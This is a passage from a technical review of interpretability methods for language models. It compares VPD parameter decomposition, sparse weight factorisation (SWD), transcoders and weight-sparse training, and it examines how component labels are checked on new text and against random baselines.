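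This is a good argument about noise, but it may not fully explain the result at 160 steps. The opponent had to use the same masks on all 128 texts, so it couldn't tailor them to any one text, yet it still ruined the predictions on average across the batch. But it had tens of thousands of masks to adjust, and the table gives the damage on the same texts used to choose them. Testing the masks on new texts would help distinguish noise from a real flaw, since damage from noise should mostly disappear. Bushnaq and colleagues don't defend the current level of robustness, and suspect that a substantially higher one is achievable.

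The number of steps can't serve as a standard for robustness because it depends on the search. The paper calls its optimiser relatively primitive, and a better one might do the same damage in fewer steps. The paper suggests judging robustness by the ablations that people would actually want to make, which leaves the standard up to whoever uses the decomposition.

One use of a decomposition is to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model. Researchers could run a fairly definite test of whether a decomposition supports this use. They would sample many groups of texts, keep every subcomponent that is important on any text in a group, and measure how the error grows with the size of the group. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this use. Other uses need other standards. Someone deleting a subject from a model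 may be able to accept an occasional odd result, but someone trying to rule out a rare behaviour can't dismiss a failure because it is rare. A claim that a decomposition is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablations and texts it covers.

### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The team replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy increased for a given number of active parts.

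There is no single fair way to count active parts, so the comparison uses three. Suppose every method has ten active parts per module, where a module is one weight matrix for VPD and one layer's dictionary for a transcoder.

| Way of counting | VPD | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active parts used to rebuild one MLP's output | 20 | 10 | 25 on average |
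| Numbers contained in the active parts, per layer | 76,800 | 15,360 | 26,880 on average |

VPD's count doubles in the second row because an MLP has two matrices. The cross-layer count grows because features from earlier layers also contribute. The third row adjusts for size: an MLP subcomponent contains 3,840 numbers, a per-layer feature contains 1,536, and a cross-layer feature has one read vector and up to four write vectors.

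VPD had the smaller increase in loss under all three definitions, including the third, which is the least favourable to it. But it had an advantage because it learns to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output, including details that may not affect the predictions. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million, although more data might not have helped the transcoders much.

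Bushnaq and colleagues therefore retrained the transcoders to preserve the final predictions. With all four transcoders in place, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace only one MLP at a time. If the transcoders computed what the MLPs compute, the choice would hardly matter.

| Method | Increase in CE, tested as trained | Increase in CE, tested differently |
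|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer, trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer, trained one MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD, in all three tests | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, VPD no longer has the best trade-off. The best transcoders beat it in their training conditions, but most of them fail badly in others. They probably learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors, which helps prediction but is not something the original MLPs do.

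VPD's stability is a strength, but its training also covered more conditions. Each training step masks a random selection of matrices, so VPD is trained under conditions similar to all three tests, while each transcoder was trained for only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three would be a fairer comparison.

VPD's figures in this table are also puzzling. Keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23. Doing the same in the MLPs alone would be expected to raise it less, but the table shows a larger increase. The two experiments may have used different settings, so the numbers are best compared only within each experiment.

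### Are transformers sparse enough?

VPD's developers consider the method more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper doubted this because the method relies on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many. The commenter gave the example of circuits behind deceptive behaviour, which might be rarely active on the original training text but active much more often after further training.

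One of the developers replied that VPD can find components in constant use. In layer 1, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens, and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. VPD has trouble telling circuits apart when a layer contains many that are all in constant use.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the model needs each of two circuits in a matrix on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently. If VPD finds the two circuits, their importances add up to $2f$ per token on average. If it finds two mixtures of them instead, both mixtures are important whenever either circuit is, and the total is $2(2f - f^2)$. The correct answer lowers the importance penalty by the fraction

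$$\frac{1-f}{2-f}.$$

The saving from separating two circuits is 47% if the model needs each on a tenth of tokens, 9% if it needs each on nine tenths, and zero if it always needs both. In theory, therefore, separating even very common circuits brings VPD some benefit, unless the model always needs them at the same time. In practice, a saving of a few per cent may be too small for the optimiser to find, and the developer did not know how well VPD would separate two very common circuits.

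About 2% of the live subcomponents account for most of the model's performance on an average token, but 0.2 nats of that performance are spread over parts that VPD classifies as unimportant. The optimisation could have failed, or the last part of a transformer's performance might not be sparse. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importances with a sliding scale, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account or a longer, more accurate one. This would show how many more parts each improvement requires, which is the subject of the disagreement.

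The computation required is a separate obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance has about 19 times as many weights as the matrices it analyses. At that ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would need a predictor with more than 130 billion. Nobody has shown that the ratio must stay the same, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger predictors, and deeper models may need a longer adversarial search at each training step.

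A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, still used the same 67-million-parameter model and the same decomposition. Decomposing larger models only for a chosen set of texts might take less compute, but it would reveal only the subcomponents relevant to those texts. Vigouroux and Sharkey studied memorised sequences in a model with 12 blocks, three times as many as the 67-million-parameter model has, but recovering selected mechanisms doesn't show that a complete decomposition is feasible at that depth.

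## Factorising a matrix into two sparse matrices

VPD takes a lot of compute because it has to learn which components the network needs at every token. Yan, Huang and colleagues avoid this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026). Their method, SWD, limits how many connections each component has, but not how many components are active at once. It doesn't need a network to predict importance, so they could try it on single matrices from models with up to 27 billion parameters.

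### Units with few connections

SWD approximates a weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Yan and colleagues write activations as rows, so the matrix turns an activation $h$ into $hW$, and the first factor does the reading. Column $i$ of $A$ is the read direction of bottleneck unit $i$, and row $i$ of $B$ is its write direction:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (hA_{:,i})\,B_{i,:} .$$

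Each unit is a rank-one component, as in the SVD, but many entries in its two vectors are zero. Each nonzero entry is an edge connecting the unit to one input or output coordinate.

Two sparse factors can still produce a dense matrix. A unit with ten read edges and ten write edges contains 20 numbers but contributes to 100 entries of the product. In *Two Sparse Matrices Are Better than One*, Boža and Macko (2024) used such products to make networks smaller. They called the method Double Sparse Factorization, and SWD uses their solver.

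The factors are sparse only in relative terms. The second MLP matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small connects 3,072 neurons to 768 residual-stream coordinates. At a sparsity of 0.5, the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, shared among 768 units. Under the published settings, an average unit reads from 1,344 neurons at a sparsity of 0.5 and 576 at 0.75, and writes to 192 coordinates in both cases. This is a large reduction from the 3,840 connections of an SVD component, but nobody could work out a unit's role by reading through several hundred connections.

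### Fitting the factors

For a budget of $K$ nonzero entries, Yan and colleagues choose the factors that best preserve the matrix's outputs on a sample of text:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K ,$$

where $\lVert A\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $A$. The average error equals

$$\operatorname{tr}\left[(W-AB)^\top G\,(W-AB)\right], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[h^\top h] .$$

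The matrix $G$ gives the average squared size of the activations in each direction. If this is 100 times as large in one direction as in another, the same error in the weights adds 100 times as much to the objective there. The variant that needs no data replaces $G$ with the identity matrix, so all directions count equally and the objective becomes the squared error in the weights.

Finding the best factors exactly is computationally infeasible. The solver therefore holds one factor fixed while improving the other, then switches. Each update is a regression with a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients, which the solver handles with ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). ADMM keeps two copies of the factor. One copy fits the data without the limit, the other keeps only the largest entries, and a correction term that accumulates their differences pulls the two together. For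 GPT-2, Yan and colleagues alternated between the factors 40 times, with five ADMM steps per update. Finally, the solver fixes the positions of the zeros and refits the remaining values of one factor.

On the GPT-2 matrix at a sparsity of 0.75, the product of the factors fitted without data differed from $W$ by 36.6% of the size of $W$ (the square root of its summed squared entries). Fitting the factors to sample text increased the difference to 41.5%, but the model predicted text better. In the main experiment, factors fitted to text at this sparsity raised the loss by only 0.008 nats. So the model can predict text almost as well despite a large error in the weights, but SWD's units only roughly meet Braun and colleagues' requirement that components add up to the weights.

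The units are not unique either. Yan and colleagues say they can depend on the objective, the sample text, the starting point and the sparsity budget. The solver starts with one factor equal to the identity, so each unit in the GPT-2 matrix at first writes to a single coordinate.

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates in a way that the SVD does not. The read edges go to neurons, which the nonlinearity treats separately, but the write edges go to coordinates of the residual stream. A rotation of the residual stream that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged would usually make a write direction with 192 nonzero entries dense. The number of write edges therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates, unless training has given those coordinates a meaning.

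### From units to a circuit

In these experiments, a circuit is a set of units that accounts for a model's performance on one task. Yan and colleagues used three tasks mentioned earlier (predicting the later year in a date range, the indirect object and the gendered pronoun) and a docstring task, in which the model must continue a Python function's description with the right argument name.

1. For each example, compute the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answers minus the average logit of the wrong ones.
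2. Multiply each unit's activation by the gradient of the margin with respect to that activation. Set negative results to zero and average over the training examples.
3. Rank the units by this score and select the top $k$.
4. On new examples, fix all the other units at their average activations and measure the margin. Then do the reverse, fixing the selected units and leaving the others alone.

If $Q$ is the average margin, the two measures are

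$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{Q_{\text{only selected}}}{Q_{\text{all units}}}, \qquad \text{necessity drop} = Q_{\text{all units}} - Q_{\text{without selected}} .$$

Suppose the margin is 4 with all units, 3.6 with only the selected ones and 1 without them. The sufficiency is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the necessity drop is 4 − 1 = 3. Sufficiency can exceed 1, because the units left out may have pushed the output towards a wrong answer.

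A circuit's size is the number of either its selected units or its active edges, which are the nonzero entries in those units' read and write directions. Fixing one unit changes only its own term in the matrix's output, but units in the first MLP matrix still interact through the nonlinearity that follows.

High sufficiency is easy to reach if the matrix matters little for the task, since the rest of the model keeps working. With the variant that needs no data, three units were enough for a sufficiency of 0.96 on the docstring task. These units may be very important, or the model may hardly need this matrix to find the argument name. Comparing the result with the sufficiency of an empty circuit would help to show which is true. On the date task, a sufficiency of 0.99 took 256 units.

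### Single matrices in five models

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and in four models from Alibaba's Qwen families. They compared SWD with transcoders and with a modified version of VPD. The table shows how many tokens were used to fit each replacement and how much the replacement increased cross-entropy. The SWD results use a sparsity of 0.5, and the transcoder results are for the narrower of the two they tried.

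| Model | SWD | Transcoder | Modified VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384; 0.0009 | 2.0 million; 0.0005 | 4.2 million; 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024; 0.0012 | 25.2 million; 0.0017 | 16.8 million; 0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024; 0.0007 | 33.6 million; −0.0001 | 4.2 million; 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048; 0.0007 | 25.2 million; 0.0015 | 16.8 million; 0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048; −0.0004 | 134 million; 0.0004 | 200 million; 0.0018 |

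SWD needed less than 1% of the tokens that the other methods used, though this figure doesn't account for computation. Loss increases very little with every method, partly because a single matrix has little influence on a large model. The slight improvement in the 27-billion-parameter model is probably noise.

In general, Yan and colleagues compared circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001 nats. The modified VPD missed this limit on the largest model, and they kept it there as a reference. On all four tasks in GPT-2, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with substantially fewer active edges than the other methods, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. (They left out the date task for Qwen, because its numerical answers don't fit in one token.)

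### Does counting edges favour SWD?

Counting edges favours SWD because it is the only method compared here that limits them. In the GPT-2 matrix, each transcoder feature or VPD subcomponent can have up to 3,840 edges, while an SWD unit has 1,536 on average at a sparsity of 0.5. SWD would have fewer edges in total even if it needed twice as many units.

Two published figures allow an estimate of how much of the advantage comes from this. When Yan and colleagues set ablated units to zero instead of their averages, SWD at a sparsity of 0.75 needed 12,303 edges to reach a sufficiency of 1 on the date task, and the narrower transcoder needed 184,320. Dividing each count by the edges per unit gives about 16 SWD units and 48 transcoder features. The fifteenfold difference is therefore roughly a factor of three from fewer units and a factor of five from fewer edges per unit. However, SWD was the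 less accurate replacement, with a loss about 0.008 nats higher.

SWD also did better by number of units in the matched GPT-2 comparison, so its advantage there does not come only from the choice of measure. But the test was a poor fit for transcoders, which normally replace a whole MLP, including the nonlinearity. Here the transcoder had to imitate a single linear map, and Braun and colleagues expect transcoders to split features without limit in that case. When Yan and colleagues replaced both matrices of the MLP, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity drop, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and of selected units.

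They also tested whether any factorisation would give small circuits, using two that reproduce the GPT-2 matrix exactly. One was the full SVD. The other used 768 random perpendicular write directions, with read directions calculated to make the product equal $W$. Both needed more active edges than SWD, which poor fidelity cannot explain. But each unit in these two factorisations has 3,840 edges by construction, so the number of units is again more informative. By that measure, the SVD and the random directions were competitive with SWD on the indirect-object task and, at low levels of necessity, on the docstring task. SWD needed fewer units in most other cases. Where random directions give circuits as small as SWD's, small size is not evidence that SWD has found the network's real parts.

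The controls leave out the neurons themselves, which are an exact factorisation that is already sparse. A neuron in this matrix has one read edge and 768 write edges, half as many as an average SWD unit has at a sparsity of 0.5. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders. SWD might still need fewer edges than circuits built from neurons, but comparisons with the SVD and a random basis can't show that.

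### Why VPD dropped out of the circuit comparison

Yan and colleagues also trained VPD in its original configuration, which is trained to preserve the whole model's predictions. On the GPT-2 matrix, no checkpoint up to 1.64 billion tokens matched the other methods' loss closely enough, so they left this configuration out of the circuit comparison. The modified version, which they call VPD-Recon-CI, is trained to reproduce the matrix's output instead.

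The failure is evidence that VPD is slow and difficult to apply to a new model, which is consistent with how much tuning Bushnaq and colleagues say it needs. The failure doesn't show that VPD's components form larger circuits, because nobody measured those circuits.

The fidelity test was also harder for VPD than for SWD. Yan and colleagues measured SWD's loss with every unit switched on, but measured VPD's after its predictor had scaled down the components that seemed unnecessary at each token. In the 67-million-parameter model, nearly all of the increase in loss came from leaving out those components. The new runs also used a much weaker predictor, a small MLP with a hidden width of 128 rather than an eight-layer transformer.

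Results for the modified version don't necessarily apply to VPD either. The modified version's stated objective combines the error in the matrix's output with a penalty on importance, but it doesn't include masks chosen to do damage, which are central to VPD's claim to mechanistic faithfulness. Yan and colleagues did not test SWD's units against such masks, so their experiments compare the methods' circuit sizes but not their mechanistic faithfulness.

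### Training with sparse weights from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the proportion of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many residual-stream coordinates takes many weights, so this training makes single coordinates more likely to have a meaning. GPT-2's training had no such constraint.

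Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. To find a circuit, they learned which neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of the residual stream to keep, with a penalty on the number kept. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than in a dense one. Part of this difference again comes from the measure, since almost every possible connection in a dense model counts as an edge.

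Their analysis of individual circuits is more persuasive. They explain the whole circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

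Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of the same ability, partly because current hardware is built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The method also involves training a new model, whereas people usually want to understand an existing one. To link a sparse model to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of the dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. They describe this work as preliminary.

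Their circuits may also be less faithful than they look. Gao and colleagues fixed the removed parts at their average values, but found in early experiments that substituting values from other training texts was a much harder test. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations.

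Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with a learned search than with attribution ranking, at every level of accuracy. Yan and colleagues used attribution to rank the units for every method, so their circuits are probably larger than necessary. A better search might help some methods more than others and change the comparison.

### Replacing all 48 matrices of GPT-2

Yan and colleagues compared SWD with sparse pretraining by replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factors. The factors contained 26.8 million nonzero entries, compared with 84.9 million weights in the originals. Errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the model's cross-entropy was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero values on 16.4 million tokens without changing which entries were zero, and the cross-entropy fell to 3.44. A model they trained with sparse weights from the start, with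 almost exactly as many nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. SWD used less than 1% as many tokens, not counting the text on which OpenAI had originally trained GPT-2.

The most important comparison would be with the original GPT-2, but Yan and colleagues show its loss only as a dotted line on a graph. Without the number, we can't tell from the figures of 3.90 and 3.44 how much of the model's ability the replacement preserved.

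Fine-tuning also makes it less certain that the factors describe GPT-2's computation. It minimised the loss on the next token rather than the difference from GPT-2's predictions, so the factors could have moved towards a different computation that predicts the text equally well. Some of the improvement may also have come from adapting to the educational web pages used for both fine-tuning and evaluation, which were not GPT-2's training data.

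The sparse model was not a good example of Gao and colleagues' approach either. Yan and colleagues evaluated it 58% of the way through its training schedule, before it had become as sparse as planned. About 32% of the weights in its 48 matrices were still nonzero, and it had no limit on activations.

The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on the date and pronoun tasks. On the docstring and indirect-object tasks, ablating the selected units in the sparse model did almost no harm or even helped, while SWD's units still passed the test. However, Yan and colleagues could select only MLP neurons in the sparse model. Identifying an indirect object depends heavily on attention heads, so ablating MLP neurons might have had little effect however well the sparse model's weights were organised.

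## Whether the components can be read, and how readings mislead

A circuit with few units helps a researcher only if someone can say what the units do, usually with a short label such as "forms of the verb *to be*". A label may be checked by a quick look at a few texts or by a test on text that wasn't used to write it, and far fewer labels pass the test.

### Where a label comes from

A researcher can label a component by listing the vocabulary tokens closest to its write direction, as Millidge and Black did with singular directions. This works best in late layers. The list for a singular direction can change because its sign is arbitrary or because its strength is nearly equal to another direction's.

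The other common source is text. The researcher runs the model on a large sample, collects the passages in which the component is most active, and looks for what they have in common. These passages show what the component responds to, while the token list shows what it writes. The two can differ without either being wrong. For example, one of Molina's components in GPT-2 responds to "Dairy" and writes "USDA".

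Labelling by hand is slow. At Millidge and Black's pace of 960 directions in six hours, one person would need about 62 hours to label the 9,972 live subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model. Researchers therefore often give the passages to another language model and ask it for a description.

An automated label depends on the model that writes it and the labelling method. Neuronpedia, a website that collects these labels, shows several for one sparse autoencoder feature in the language model Qwen3-32B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the label "the impact, the most, the risks". GPT-5 mini, with a different labelling method, described the feature as a detector of common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Only GPT-5 mini's label implies that the feature is active on "is" in "It is cold", so at least one of the labels is wrong or incomplete.

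Many of the attention subcomponents that VPD found in layer 1 of the small model have simple labels. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query subcomponent that is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and a key subcomponent that is active on words that often come before them, such as "there" and "it". One value subcomponent is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on words for positions in time or space, such as "December" and "South". An output subcomponent is active on titles and introductions, particularly those of scientific papers.

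The automated labelling also seems to have missed that two of the 15 live query subcomponents in this layer are mostly active on the tokens just after the first token of a text. When a language model labels subcomponents by what their active tokens mean, it can easily miss a pattern in where those tokens occur.

Passages are even less useful for the query and key subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, because both are important almost everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues worked out this pair's role from the weights instead. Together, they strongly raise the attention score between nearby tokens, but have a weak or negative effect at longer distances. To check this reading, the researchers ablated the layer's query subcomponents. Only ablating the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

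### Picking the odd one out

Intruder detection, the odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used, measures whether a component's passages have something in common without requiring a label. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the language model that acts as judge recognises the intruder in a fraction $q$ of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{5},$$

so a score of 60% means that it recognises the intruder only half the time.

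Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on VPD's subcomponents and on transcoders, using causal importance to determine where a subcomponent is active. VPD's scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The subcomponents then scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions.

They justify the cut by noting that it raises the model's cross-entropy by only 0.01 nats. This is a good reason to ignore these weak importances when explaining average performance, and the comparison is not obviously unfair, because the transcoders also keep only their strongest activations in each batch. But the higher score only covers tokens on which a subcomponent is clearly important, so it doesn't show that the subcomponent has a coherent role on the others. A weak importance could also matter a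 lot on a few tokens without raising the average loss much.

Intruder detection also favours narrow components. A dictionary with a separate feature for every group of nearly identical passages would score almost perfectly but reveal little about the general rules the model has learned. To test for such splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many available subcomponents as in their main decomposition. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD therefore doesn't keep splitting its subcomponents as more become available, which makes its intruder scores more convincing. The stable count doesn't show that the subcomponents are the right ones, or even that each run found the same ones.

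The evidence for SWD is much weaker. Yan and colleagues examined six bottleneck units and found that four had to do with numbers. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share of such units could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The researchers also labelled the units by inspection, and someone who has just seen one unit respond to numbers may be quicker to see numbers in the next. The result suggests that some units have a recognisable theme, but it isn't enough to judge whether SWD's units are more or less readable than VPD's or a transcoder's.

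### A subcomponent can be active without being needed

The word "active" has two meanings for VPD's subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues use both. It can mean that a subcomponent has a high causal importance, so the model needs it at that token. It can also refer to the subcomponent's activation,

$$a = \lVert u\rVert\,(v^\top x),$$

which measures how far the input $x$ lies along the read direction $v$, scaled by the length of the write vector $u$.

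A subcomponent's activation and its causal importance can differ. In the second layer of the toy model of superposition, the subcomponent for an absent feature can have an activation of about 0.31, but its causal importance should be zero because the ReLU removes its effect. With superposition, many subcomponents interact with an input in this way without affecting the final output.

Labels based on activation can therefore include many passages on which the subcomponent makes no difference. Labels based on importance avoid this problem, but they can reflect distinctions that the subcomponent can't make, because a separate transformer predicts importance from the whole text, including later words. For example, suppose that a subcomponent responds equally to every "it", but the model needs the subcomponent only when "is" follows. A label based on importance might then be "*it* before *is*".

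Importance also has no sign. A subcomponent may do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. If a researcher sorts the passages by importance alone, passages for both jobs end up in the same list and the subcomponent looks incoherent. Separating the passages by the sign of the activation would show that it has two coherent jobs.

### Testing a description on new text

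A label is more convincing if it predicts where a component will matter on text that wasn't used to write the label. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran this kind of test on individual weights (single entries in a matrix) rather than learned components. They tested Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

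For each weight, the procedure is as follows.

1. Set the weight to zero and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at every token.
2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Ask a language model for short Python functions that pick out such tokens, and generate 100 candidates.
4. Score all the candidates and keep the best one.
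5. Score that function again on new text.

The score measures whether the function finds the places where the weight matters. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the original cross-entropy, and let $\Delta$ be the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. Now restore the weight only at the tokens the function picks out, and call the result $\mathrm{CE}_f$. Then restore it only at all the other tokens, and call that result $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$. The two measures are

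$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta}.$$

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose deleting the weight everywhere raises the cross-entropy by 0.00040 nats. Restoring it at the chosen tokens leaves an increase of 0.00004, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00032, so the inverse is 0.2. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Here those are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75.

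A function that picks every token would score perfectly, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, but it would be useless as a description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject functions that pick more than half of the tokens. A function that picks half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

One of the clearest successes is a weight in the Python model that matters on the words "import" and "from". Its function has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Overall, the results depended heavily on how strictly the functions were tested.

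| Model | Same text | New text | Robust on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are the shares of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each function on ten separate samples of new text. A weight passed only if its average score exceeded the threshold and was reliably above the score they would expect from an uninterpretable weight.

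The pass rate fell by a factor of 30 in Pythia between the first column and the last, but by a factor of only 2.5 in the sparse Python model. Most of the Pythia weights that seemed readable passed because of the particular text they were tested on. Scores across the ten samples support this, since stable differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in the sparse models but only 47% in Pythia.

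Failing the robust test doesn't always mean the description was wrong. Deleting a single weight usually has a tiny effect in a dense model, and when the effect is close to the measurement noise, even a correct description can get an unstable score. This explains some of the gap between sparse and dense models but probably not all of it, since the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Descriptions passed the robust test for about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights, those whose deletion changed the cross-entropy by at least 0.0001 nats.

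The paper's summary figures are harder to interpret. Its abstract gives a range of 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns in the table. It also concludes that the great majority of parameters in these models have explanations, but that majority includes the 98–99% of weights that are exactly zero, which are trivial to explain because they do nothing.

A passing function shows when a weight matters but not what it does. A function may fail because the kind of function tried is too limited, rather than because of the weight itself. For example, one weight in the Python model stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the function also use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83. Other weights may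 depend on the structure or meaning of a long passage, which a short function of nearby tokens can't express.

The low rate for Pythia is weak evidence about learned components of dense models. Researchers developed those components partly because single weights are poor units to label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their procedure to dense models once researchers find better units. In principle, the same test could work on VPD's subcomponents and SWD's units, because both can be switched off at some tokens and left on at others. Until someone tries this, their readability can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

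### The strongest examples are not typical

Labels based on a component's strongest examples can miss much of what it does. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for speech verbs. Its highest activations before the nonlinearity, between 3.5 and 3.9, are on words such as "announced" and "whispered". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of the neuron's 86 nonzero input weights. Six respond to speech verbs and raise the neuron's activation, while three respond to words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it. Another seven respond to commas and full stops. The neuron therefore has to separate speech verbs from similar words, which a list of its strongest examples would not show.

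In this case the simple label isn't bad, because the nonlinearity removes most of a strongly negative activation before it reaches the rest of the model. Rank-one components have no nonlinearity of their own, so a singular direction or an SWD unit writes just as strongly at an activation of −5 as at 5. A label based only on the highest activations therefore leaves out half of the component's range.

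*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which even the strongest examples have several unrelated themes. It treats the examples as a mixture of groups and describes each group separately, which is better than giving them all one vague label. But having more groups also makes it easier to find a description that fits each one, so these labels need testing on new text even more than single labels do.

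### The best of a hundred labels

Generating many labels and keeping the best one also makes lucky matches more likely. Suppose that a useless description has a 1% chance of passing a test. If someone tries 100 such descriptions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Candidates from the same language model are not independent, so the real risk is probably lower, but not zero. In Pythia, more than half of the weights that passed on the text used to choose their descriptions failed on a single new sample.

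It is reasonable to generate many candidate descriptions, since a single attempt often misses a good one. In the sparse models, the pass rate rose with the number of candidates and levelled off at around 100 candidates, while in the dense models it stayed low throughout. A label chosen from many candidates should be tested on a different text from the one used to choose it.

The labelling model also affected the pass rates, which differed by up to about 30 percentage points when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with four language models. Stronger models found more descriptions that passed, but the order of the four networks stayed the same. A finding that 15% of a network's weights are readable therefore depends partly on the labelling model, and comparisons between networks are more reliable than the percentages.

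### What would a random network score?

A component can reflect patterns in the text even if the network hasn't learned anything. In the first attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model, for example, the query, key and value matrices receive only the embedding of the current token, so any read direction ranks the tokens of the vocabulary. Even with a random direction, the passages with the highest activations would contain the same few tokens, and a judge could easily spot a passage without them.

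Sparse autoencoders are known to have this problem. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also produce features that seem readable, and the usual average scores often don't show whether features come from learned computation. One possible reason is that the text contains overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but an average score doesn't show which ones.

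Shi and colleagues' autoencoders with nearly random directions are a different control, because the transformer was trained. A random network shows how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture, while random directions in a trained network show how much comes from the choice of components.

Some studies of weights include controls like these. Millidge and Black found no themes in random matrices, which is good evidence that their token lists reflect something learned. Bushnaq and colleagues' intruder test compares VPD with transcoders and with the 20% expected from guessing. A score above 20% rules out guessing, but a random read direction might also score well above 20%. A more informative baseline would be the judge's score on passages selected by random rank-one components in the same matrices.

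### When the training objective prefers readable parts

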